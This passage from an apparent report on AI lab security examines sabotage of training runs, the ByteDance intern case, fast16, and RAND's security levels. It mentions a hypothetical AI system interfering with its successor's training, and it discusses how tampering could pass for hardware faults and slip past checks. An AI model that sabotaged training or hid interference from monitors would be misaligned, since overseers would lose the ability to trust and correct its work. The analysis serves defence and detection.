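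The drift usually did little harm. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models trained on faulty machines scored about as well as the one trained on the healthy machine, and their answers differed from its answers no more than if the training data had been reordered. But on one set of questions, the loss spiked during training on three machines. Two of those models recovered. The third model's loss spiked near the end of training, and it scored zero, compared with 91 per cent for the model trained on the healthy machine.

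These experiments used one machine at a time, and the spikes appeared only in fine-tuning. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found a similar range of effects in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults looked like harmless numerical noise, while others led to loss spikes or lasting changes in the weights. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults deliberately and found that the consequences depended partly on where in the calculation the faults occurred. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so it is uncertain how often each outcome occurs in them.

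Software mistakes are another common source of faults, and they caused most of ByteDance's memory errors. The training method can also be at fault, as Moonshot found when Muon, its rule for adjusting weights, let attention scores grow out of control. In 2026 researchers reported that Muon can also cause neuron death, in which some of a model's internal units stop contributing. A run with this problem doesn't crash, and the model may keep improving, but less than it should.

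### Why tampering could pass for bad luck

Engineers judge a run by its speed, its training error and the test scores of saved versions, all of which vary for ordinary reasons. ByteDance's utilisation changed by far more than 5 per cent during its runs, so a hidden change that slowed training by 5 per cent would be hard to see. That slowdown would add four or five days to a three-month run.

Nobody knows exactly how good the finished model should have been. A lab can forecast the result from smaller runs, but it won't spend tens of millions of dollars on a second full-size run to check that forecast.

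The usual response to a fault can also leave its cause unknown. Engineers restart the job, swap some machines or go back to older code, and move on when training works again. This makes sense when thousands of chips are idle, and most faults that disappear after a restart are probably passing glitches.

A saboteur has to choose between doing serious damage and staying hidden. In *AI Integrity*, Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which gives it hidden behaviour that serves the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, because labs monitor performance and test their models. If someone altered the weights directly, for instance, the training error would jump compared with the lab's records for earlier saved versions. (A subverted model might train without any trouble, so buggy runs are not a useful sign of subversion.)

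Tampering slight enough to pass for noise may achieve very little. Training repeatedly corrects the weights, and in experiments by Ma and colleagues it absorbed most of the errors from faulty chips. A 5 per cent slowdown that nobody noticed for a year would set a lab back about 18 days, too little to decide a race in which the leader is six months ahead.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation of tampering with AI training is against an insider and involves no foreign state. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had fired an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its models, according to Fortune (2024). Rumours spread online that the interference affected 8,000 graphics chips and cost more than $10 million. ByteDance called these figures badly exaggerated and said its main models were unaffected.

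ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). This was an unusually large claim against an intern, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). The company alleged that Tian had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024).

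The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, and to forfeit his internship pay. It treated his conduct as a breach of contract, according to *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews. ByteDance's appeal was still under way in October 2026, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (凤凰网科技, 2026), from the Chinese media company Phoenix.

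On a podcast that month, Tian admitted having a chatbot write a program that made another intern's jobs stop or freeze, and said he had used it about five times in roughly ten days. He said he did this because the other intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs and managers had done nothing about it. He denied any wider sabotage but said he accepted the damages the court had set.

Former colleagues published a long technical report on the afternoon the podcast came out, and it described something much more serious.

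| Account | Duration | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | June and July 2024 | One research project |
| Tian, 2026 | About five times in ten days | Another intern's jobs |
| Former colleagues, 2026 | March to 30 July 2024 | At least two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |

LlamaGen was a small image-generation research project, and Goku was a larger one for video. The former colleagues allege that Tian made the interference look like hardware trouble, and that it also took up the time of staff who maintained the company's computing systems. They say colleagues caught him in the act on 30 July.

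*双面田柯宇* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), warns that these are one side's claims and that Tian had not yet answered them. Phoenix's reporters checked three people who had signed the report. All three had been interns at ByteDance, and two were joint first authors of Goku. They probably saw the problems themselves, but that doesn't prove who caused every failure.

If Tian's account is right, ByteDance stopped him within about ten days, but if the former colleagues are right, he went on for more than four months at a company with very good engineers. LlamaGen used fewer than 100 chips, though, and a company may watch a small experiment less closely than its flagship run.

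Another Chinese insider, an algorithm engineer named Wang, received a much heavier punishment. He worked in a company's AI-generated short drama department, and was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system and had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), describes this as Beijing's first criminal case of sabotaging an AI model and does not connect it to any foreign government.

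### Stuxnet and fast16

States have also carried out sabotage that looked like technical failure. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. When a machine breaks while its instruments look normal, engineers tend to suspect a fault in the machine rather than sabotage.

Fast16 is older and less famous sabotage software, but it more closely resembles an attack on a training run because it interfered with calculations, introducing small, systematic errors into the results of specialised engineering and physics programs. *fast16* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, dates the software's main components to 2005. One likely target was LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and which appears in public reporting on Iran's nuclear research. A further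 analysis, *Fast16*, concluded that the software tampered with simulations of high-explosive detonations, "almost certainly" to sabotage nuclear weapons research.

Checking the calculation on a separate system would have exposed the errors, but fast16 could spread to other computers on the same network, so a researcher who repeated the calculation on a neighbouring machine might have got the same wrong answer. Its developers also took care not to slow the computers it infected. Someone uploaded part of fast16 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, nearly ten years before the analysis appeared. Hardly any of those programs flag it even now.

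It is less certain who made fast16 and what it achieved. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that the name appears in a leaked list the US National Security Agency used to avoid clashes with friendly operations, and that SentinelOne's evidence indicates the United States may have developed the malware. Reversemode's *Inside fast16's physics sabotage engine* (2026) describes Iran as a plausible target. SentinelLABS could not identify all the programs fast16 attacked, so it could not say exactly what the sabotage was for.

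*A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, credits SentinelOne with highly skilled technical work. But it disputes the claim that fast16 moves the start of state cyber sabotage back five years, and calls the timing of the publication psychological warfare in the Middle East. Neither objection casts doubt on the central finding that someone built software to corrupt scientific calculations without being noticed.

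A similar attack might do less harm to a training run. People designing a device rely on the exact numbers from a simulation, so a small error can mislead them. But a language model learns from trillions of words, and no single number matters much.

### Sabotage as a strategy between states

None of these cases proves that a foreign state has tampered with a frontier lab's training run. The two Chinese cases involve employees and their own companies, and Stuxnet and fast16 attacked other kinds of systems. But some strategists expect governments to consider tampering with training runs.

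Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state racing alone towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, would threaten its rivals' survival. The state could dominate them if the project succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control of the AI. Rivals would therefore have reason to threaten sabotage, from "covert operations that degrade training runs" to physical attacks on data centres.

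Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and make those centres more transparent to rivals.

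A secret attack doesn't deter a lab that mistakes the damage for a bug. The lab repairs the cluster and tries again, without learning that a rival objects to the project. A government could announce a general threat and keep its operations secret, but then the lab might blame it for accidents too. Arnold points out that outsiders can badly misjudge a rival's progress, so a state might also sabotage a project that was no threat to it.

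Banerjee and Aarne think state sabotage of AI models is unlikely at current levels of capability. In their view, the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI, and AI is not yet essential for developing weapons. States also have a limited supply of secret software flaws to exploit, and they risk retaliation if a victim traces an attack to them. But Banerjee and Aarne expect the incentives to grow as AI becomes more important to the military. They also consider it "quite plausible" that attackers would introduce bugs into training systems to slow a rival down, especially during an intense arms race, but they don't analyse that kind of attack further.

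A country that is stealing from a lab has another reason to leave the lab's training runs alone. Sabotage could prompt an investigation that exposes the spy, and it would delay the lab's work on the methods the spy was going to steal next. A rival that is a few months behind and has a reliable source probably gains more from keeping that source than from slowing one run. Sabotage becomes more attractive if the rival believes the next model would put the leader permanently ahead.

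Even proven tampering would not necessarily be the work of a foreign state. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, but they also list employees with personal grievances, some of whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit. They also raise the possibility that an AI system with goals its makers did not intend could interfere with the training of its successor, though they thought current systems were not yet capable enough.

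### How suspicious is an unexplained fault?

Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 anomalies is tampering, and that investigators fail to explain 90 per cent of tampering cases but only 5 per cent of ordinary faults.

Out of 100,000 anomalies, 100 would be tampering, and 90 of those would stay unexplained. The other 99,900 would be ordinary, and 4,995 of those would also stay unexplained. The chance that an unexplained fault is tampering is therefore

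90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

Tampering is 18 times as likely as an ordinary fault to stay unexplained, but ordinary faults are so much more common that they still account for more than 98 per cent of unexplained cases. A run with 175 interruptions, like ByteDance's three-month run, would have about nine unexplained interruptions even without tampering.

The next table varies two of the assumptions and keeps the 90 per cent fixed.

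| Share of anomalies that are tampering | 5% of ordinary faults unexplained | 1% unexplained | 0.1% unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |

A lab that has just found an intruder in its training systems has reason to use a higher row. It might move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and an unexplained fault would then have a 15 per cent chance of being tampering. That justifies an investigation, though an ordinary cause is still much more likely. Evidence that someone has copied documents should change the estimate less, since reading a file doesn't require access to a running job.

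An unexplained fault is more likely to be sabotage if the lab is good at explaining ordinary faults. If a lab could explain all but one in 1,000 of its ordinary faults, nearly half of its unexplained faults would be sabotage under the original assumption. A lab that is bad at finding ordinary bugs therefore has little chance of recognising sabotage.

A series of strange faults is stronger evidence of tampering than a single fault, but only if the faults are independent. If the faults in a series are either all tampering or all ordinary, and the initial chance of tampering is 1 in 1,000, two independent unexplained faults raise that chance to about 24 per cent and three raise it to 85 per cent. In practice, one bad chip or one mistake in a shared program can cause dozens of related failures. Investigators can therefore learn more from the pattern of faults than from their number. Faults that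 recur on a particular machine suggest a hardware problem, while faults that recur in one project across different machines suggest a problem with its code, its data or someone with access to them.

### Reruns, separate clusters and signed files

The most direct test is an exact rerun, in which engineers go back to a version of the model saved before the trouble and repeat the same steps with the same code and data on different machines. Even healthy machines would normally give slightly different results, because chips round off numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The engineers therefore have to keep the order the same in every run, as Ma and colleagues did, so that healthy machines agree exactly.

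If the problem disappears on the new machines, the old ones were probably at fault. If it recurs in exactly the same form, the cause is more likely in the code, the data or the settings. The engineers can then repeat the steps with copies of the code and data that they know nobody has changed.

| Result of the test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The fault disappears on other machines | A hardware fault or, much less often, tampering with the original machines |
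| The fault returns on other machines but disappears with trusted copies of the files | Someone changed a file, by mistake or on purpose |
| The fault returns even with the trusted copies | A mistake in the approved code, data or method, or a harmful change that someone approved |

None of these results proves sabotage, since an employee may have edited a shared file carelessly. Investigators need access records and perhaps an interview to find out why the file was changed.

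A fault that vanishes under inspection does not necessarily mean that a saboteur was warned, either. Ma and colleagues found that one faulty machine hardly ever made errors when they checked every part of the calculation, but its results differed at every training step when they checked less often. The extra checks reduced the load on the chips, and this defect appeared mainly under heavy load.

A lab can also check for errors continuously. For example, Ma and colleagues suggest keeping a spare copy of the model that repeats the work of a different regular copy at each step and compares the results. With K2's layout of 256 chips per copy, a cluster of 10,240 chips holds 40 copies. One spare would add 2.5 per cent to the number of chips and check every copy once every 40 steps. Google ran a similar scanner on standby machines when it trained Gemini. A technique that needs less computation,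 based on checksums, tests whether a calculation's totals add up, but it did not catch the faults reliably.

More targeted protection can add little to the running time, at least in small models. Xia and colleagues kept training close to normal despite the faults they introduced, while adding 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time. That would add between about 19 hours and three days to the 47-day run in the earlier example. Altenbernd and colleagues found that repeating the latest training step whenever a check flagged a possible fault was an effective remedy.

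These methods are designed for faulty chips and would miss many kinds of tampering. If someone has changed the training code, the spare copy runs the changed code too and gets the same result. Fast16 spread to neighbouring computers, so repeating a calculation on one of them could also give the same result. A second cluster is a much better check on tampering if it has its own administrators and passwords and gets its files from a protected source. A small cluster is enough to repeat a suspicious stretch of a small run, but a model the size of K2 needs a larger one, and some bugs appear only on the full cluster.

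The lab can use digital signatures to establish the trusted copies. It computes a short fingerprint of each approved file and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. If anyone alters even one character of the file, its fingerprint changes. Before a run starts, the cluster checks that every file still matches its signed fingerprint. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing saved versions of a model and verifying where they came from at each stage, mainly to stop an attacker from replacing the model with another one. The same check works for code and training data.

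But a signature only shows that someone with the key approved a file, not that its contents are right. An insider whose job includes changing the code can get a harmful change signed. Requiring a second engineer to review each change makes this harder, but it also slows research, and the reviewer may not recognise a subtle problem when the method is new.

### What theft and a rerun do to a lead

Theft and a failed run reduce a lead from opposite ends. The theft brings the rival forward, and the failed run holds the leader back:

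remaining lead = original lead − time the rival gains − time the leader loses

Suppose a lab is six months ahead. A rival steals its methods and gains three months, the low end of the range estimated earlier for an established Chinese lab whose compute keeps growing. The leader then finds a serious problem in its training run and loses two months repeating the run.

| What happens | Rival gains | Leader loses | Remaining lead |
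|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 6 months |
| Theft only | 3 months | 0 | 3 months |
| Failed run only | 0 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Both | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month |

If the run fails at a bad time, the lead falls to one month, whether the cause is sabotage, a defective chip or a programming mistake. One month is within the range that Aschenbrenner thought would leave no room for safety work.

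Two months is a large loss for a single fault. Labs save the model regularly, so they lose roughly the time since the last sound version plus the time it takes to find the cause. If engineers notice the problem within a day and understand it within three more, they lose about four days. To lose two months, they would have to train a damaged model for perhaps seven weeks before noticing, then spend another week or so on diagnosis. Such a delay is possible because, as Ma and colleagues found, the training error can look normal while the weights drift, but in most of their experiments the drifting models were still good. The loss would also be smaller if the lab's researchers could continue with other work during the rerun.

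The lab's managers could see their own delay by comparing the run with its schedule, and that delay would explain two of the five lost months. The other three would come from the rival's faster progress, and the lab would have little direct evidence of what caused it. If managers blamed the buggy run for all five months, they would repair the cluster without stopping the leak. A spy still in place would then pass the lessons of the repair to the rival as well.

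## What protecting know-how costs and how far labs have gone

A lab can block many of the ways its know-how leaks, but most of the barriers also slow its own researchers. How much security is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the leaks harm the lab.

### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for algorithmic insights, each matched to a grade of attacker. To reach any level, a lab also needs all the measures of the levels below it and the corresponding protection for its model weights.

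| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, private AI systems for internal tests | Very small |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices and messages, need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| 3 | Insiders, and criminal groups with up to $1 million | Formal compartments, a ban on personal devices for AI research, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
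| 4 | A standard state operation with 100 specialists and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access, networks cut off from the internet, limits on travel | Changes how the whole lab works |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion | Physically separate compartments, government-style clearances, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Security comes before convenience and even before keeping systems running |

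RAND makes a weaker claim for level 5 than for the other levels. It says a lab at level 4 can "likely" stop most standard operations by leading states, but describes its claim for level 5 only as plausible.

The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, which are ordinary good practice that many labs may already follow. Level 3 resembles what security-conscious defence contractors do. At level 4, staff must get approval for foreign travel and report relationships that could expose them to pressure. They also can't use coding assistants that send data to an outside company, so a lab would have to run its own assistant inside the protected network.

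Shielded buildings and clearance programmes can take years to set up, so a lab that waits until it needs level 5 will get it too late. RAND doesn't say which level a lab should choose. Its experts agreed that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they disagreed about whether the higher levels were worth the cost. A lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

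### Why compartmentalisation matters most

Compartmentalisation means giving employees only the secrets they need for their work. A lab can limit how many people learn a method, though it cannot stop them from remembering it. The next table uses Dean's assumption that 0.5 per cent of employees with access are leaking.

| People who know a secret | Chance that at least one is leaking |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99% |
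| 200 | 63% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 12 | 6% |

If a lab divides 1,000 people into 20 compartments of 50, it still has about five leakers, but on average they can reach the secrets of only four or five compartments instead of all 20. This assumes that leakers are scattered at random, but an intelligence agency would try to recruit people in the compartments it cared about most.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the measure with an imaginary lab in which one team has a recipe for training models with much less compute than competitors need. Dr Chen, who works on training data in another team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

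- Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen saves it on her laptop. An attacker needs to break into only one of their accounts.
- At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary because she doesn't need the recipe itself.
- At level 3, the two teams' compartments have code names. A member of the recipe team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the lab's software logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between these compartments.
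- At level 4, two people must approve the request. The summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Dr Chen's copy, and the recipe stays under separate encryption keys, so an attacker who controls all her team's servers cannot read it.
- At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrative office passes on her question, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people carry it to her building on a storage device.

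The summary covers only what Dr Chen knew to ask about. If she had read the recipe, she might have found a reason to change her plans or a way to improve the recipe. AI research often advances through such exchanges, which is why RAND calls the level 5 rule against working in several compartments "particularly challenging".

Teams that cannot see each other's records may also repeat the same failed experiments. Wasting 2 per cent of research compute would cost $100 million a year at OpenAI's 2024 spending.

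### How much slowdown a lead can bear

If security slows a lab by 10 per cent, the lab makes 0.9 years' worth of progress in a calendar year and loses 0.1 years, or 1.2 months. Its lead over a foreign rival grows only if the security costs the rival more than that:

yearly change in lead = progress denied to the rival − progress lost to security

The first term depends on how fast the rival could advance alone. The table gives the result in months of progress in methods per year, assuming that the leader's methods would normally improve threefold a year and that leaks let the rival keep pace.

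| Rival's own yearly improvement | Value of the leaks to the rival | Net gain to the leader if security stops all leaks | Net gain if it stops half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 7.6 months | +6.4 months | +2.6 months |
| 2x | 4.4 months | +3.2 months | +1.0 month |
| 2.5x | 2.0 months | +0.8 months | −0.2 months |
| 3x | None | −1.2 months | −1.2 months |

Better security would badly hurt a rival that could improve its methods only 1.5-fold a year without leaks, but it would not hurt one that could match the leader's pace alone. Against the second kind of rival, a leader slowed by its own security would lose a four-month lead in a little over three years. The case for accepting the slowdown therefore depends on how much Chinese labs gain from theft, which nobody has measured.

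The gains and losses from security are closer if it also delays data centres and training runs. If compute also grows fivefold a year, the leaks in the second row are worth only 1.8 months of total progress a year, while slowing everything by 10 per cent still loses 1.2 months.

The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration. RAND describes the burden of each level in words, without giving a percentage.

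### Why a lab may refuse to go first

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes lab security as a tragedy of the commons, in which each lab's own interest conflicts with their shared interest. A lab that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown for security loses 1.2 months a year to American competitors that don't slow down. It may not get the full benefit either, since a foreign rival can steal similar methods from a less careful lab. If all American labs slowed down equally, none would lose ground to another.

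Aschenbrenner argues that the country is better off with an advantage that grows at 90 per cent of full speed than with no advantage. This is persuasive if rivals depend heavily on leaks, but he is comparing strict security with a world in which everything leaks at once. Going by the table above, preventing a partial leak to a capable rival might not justify the same slowdown. He also expects the government to demand strict security eventually, and thinks labs will lose less time by building it up gradually than by introducing it all at once in an emergency.

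Some protection is worthwhile for a lab even if it acts alone. Aschenbrenner points to quantitative trading firms. Several people at these firms told him they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their secrets. He thinks only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them closely.

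He expects labs to need government help against a determined state, because companies can't vet staff as intensively as a government can or match its knowledge of foreign spying. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar case for unreleased models. It cites experts who believe that commercial security products cannot currently defend any internet-connected system against a state.

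### Why Dean expects secrets to stay exposed longer

Dean forecasts security for weights and secrets separately, using levels like RAND's. He defines a company as reaching a level when it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the kind of attacker that level is meant to stop. He expected the leading American company to protect its weights at level 3 in 2026 and at level 5 around the end of 2027, but did not expect it to protect its secrets at level 5 until 2028.

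A company can make weights much harder to steal by restricting the fast internet connections out of its data centres, but this does little to protect know-how that fits on a page. In early 2025 Dean thought that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain important insights. He did not expect American labs to make big changes to office or staff security before the end of 2026.

In his forecast, the change comes in 2027, when AI systems take over much of the research. The company can then cut the number of people with access to its latest secrets from about 2,000 to 200, and later to about 100. He assumes one spy is probably still among the 200 and loses access in the second cut. After that, the company needs three to six more months to isolate its networks, relocate researchers and set up surveillance by very capable AI.

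A lab that still depends on the ideas of 2,000 people could not follow this plan without severely slowing its progress. If AI takes over research later than Dean expected, the protection of secrets will probably come later too.

### What labs have promised

Anthropic's public commitments deal far more with weights than with know-how. An October 2024 entry in the change log for its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), describes plans to control access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings of a training run) through several clearance levels and compartments. Anthropic called these plans non-binding.

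Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a security standard for model weights that the company put into effect in May 2025. The standard covers theft by criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. That same month, Anthropic changed the policy to exclude from its scope all sophisticated insiders and employees compromised by a foreign state, who are the people best placed to steal training methods. Some critics doubt that the company meets even this narrower standard. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that corporate spies could include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

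Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version requires protection against insiders and recommends RAND's level 4 to the industry as a whole. The recommendation doesn't commit Anthropic to level 4, which RAND first defined for weights. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reports that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic said stopping states from stealing weights would take "extreme" measures, which he considered incompatible in the near term with developing AI at high speed.

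Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), updated on 19 October, sets out the company's current goals. Anthropic aims to make most of a long list of improvements by July 2027 to protect its "model weights, model training, etc." The public version leaves out the list, and protecting training could mean preventing sabotage rather than the theft of methods. Anthropic also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. These searches could help it catch someone stealing know-how, although their stated purpose concerns the theft and sabotage of models.

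The company has also tested how its research would work under extreme security. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), in February it proposed a small trial with isolated networks. In May it postponed the first results and said it doubted that such networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure the loss of productivity, but it gave no figure and had done little on physical security. It plans to move some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. This would help protect weights, but much of the know-how would remain where researchers write code and discuss results.

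Other labs have said less about know-how. In 2024 Google DeepMind put its protection of weights at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4, according to *Situational Awareness*. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its security and paused some internal use of its Astra model, but did so because of the model's hacking ability. Transformer also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind left a security flaw open for months after researchers reported it in May. The flaw let outsiders recover the hidden reasoning of the labs' models, which is useful for distillation.

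### Vetting and foreign staff

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes federal vetting and clearances for people who work on the most dangerous models. It also proposes that the government treat the methods for building those models as state secrets, while leaving low-risk models largely unregulated. RAND's security level 5 similarly limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine access for foreign nationals.

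The security argument is that a government can check an applicant's finances and foreign contacts far more thoroughly than an employer can. A foreign state may also threaten an employee's relatives in that country, so even a loyal one can become a risk.

But American AI research depends heavily on people from China. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of top-tier AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, about the same share as in the United States. A lab of 1,000 researchers with that mix would have 380 from China. Even if all five leakers Dean assumed were among them, excluding the whole group would remove 375 innocent people. The exclusion would also miss anyone from another country who leaked for money or under pressure.

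Some of those 375 might join Chinese labs and lawfully bring years of experience with them. Something similar happened in rocketry. In 1950 the US government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California whom it suspected of communist ties. He moved to China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles.

A lab would lose much less talent by vetting everyone who knows the details of its most valuable methods, whatever their nationality, than by excluding foreign nationals. Vetting works only if the lab limits who can see those details, because otherwise nearly every researcher would have to be vetted. American law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, so a lab that wanted to reserve certain jobs for citizens might need the government to require it.

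### What the law can do

American trade-secret law lets a lab sue for damages and ask a court to stop a competitor from using a stolen method. An individual can get up to 10 years in prison for trade-secret theft and up to 15 for economic espionage. The lab has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so a lab with weak security can lose its case.

A competitor may lawfully discover the same method independently or work it out by studying a product. A patent would prevent that for a time, but the lab would have to publish the method to get one, and a US patent does not apply in China.

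Courts are most effective against people and companies within their jurisdiction. Linwei Ding received a short sentence and was ordered to pay little restitution, whereas the hypothetical training recipe RAND describes would save hundreds of millions of dollars in compute. Even a much heavier sentence would not stop a foreign lab from using a method it had already learned.

### Letting some insights spread

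Some secrets may not be worth protecting. Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. He concludes that countries should not give up safety rules for a lead that disappears so quickly. By the same reasoning, a lab should hesitate to slow its research for a year to hide something that rivals will discover within weeks. But leaks may be part of why the gap narrowed so quickly, so the narrowing doesn't prove that better security would fail.

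A lab could decide case by case how much protection each discovery needs. An ordinary improvement that several companies are close to finding may not need its own compartment. Results from very large experiments deserve more protection because they are harder for a rival with few chips to reproduce. Any method that makes dangerous capabilities cheaper to develop also deserves more protection, even if it has little commercial value.

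Publishing also has benefits that a calculation of the lead leaves out. If a lab publishes a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model and rivals use it too, everyone is safer. American labs can also learn from the detailed reports that Moonshot and ByteDance have published, and Chinese companies might stop publishing them if nobody else shared anything.

Strict secrecy also makes a lab harder to hold to account. Arnold, who wants military-grade protection for the riskiest models, has also written extensively about the harm excessive government secrecy can do. RAND's measures include whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards, but an employee confined to one compartment at level 5 may know too little about the rest of the lab to recognise that something is wrong.
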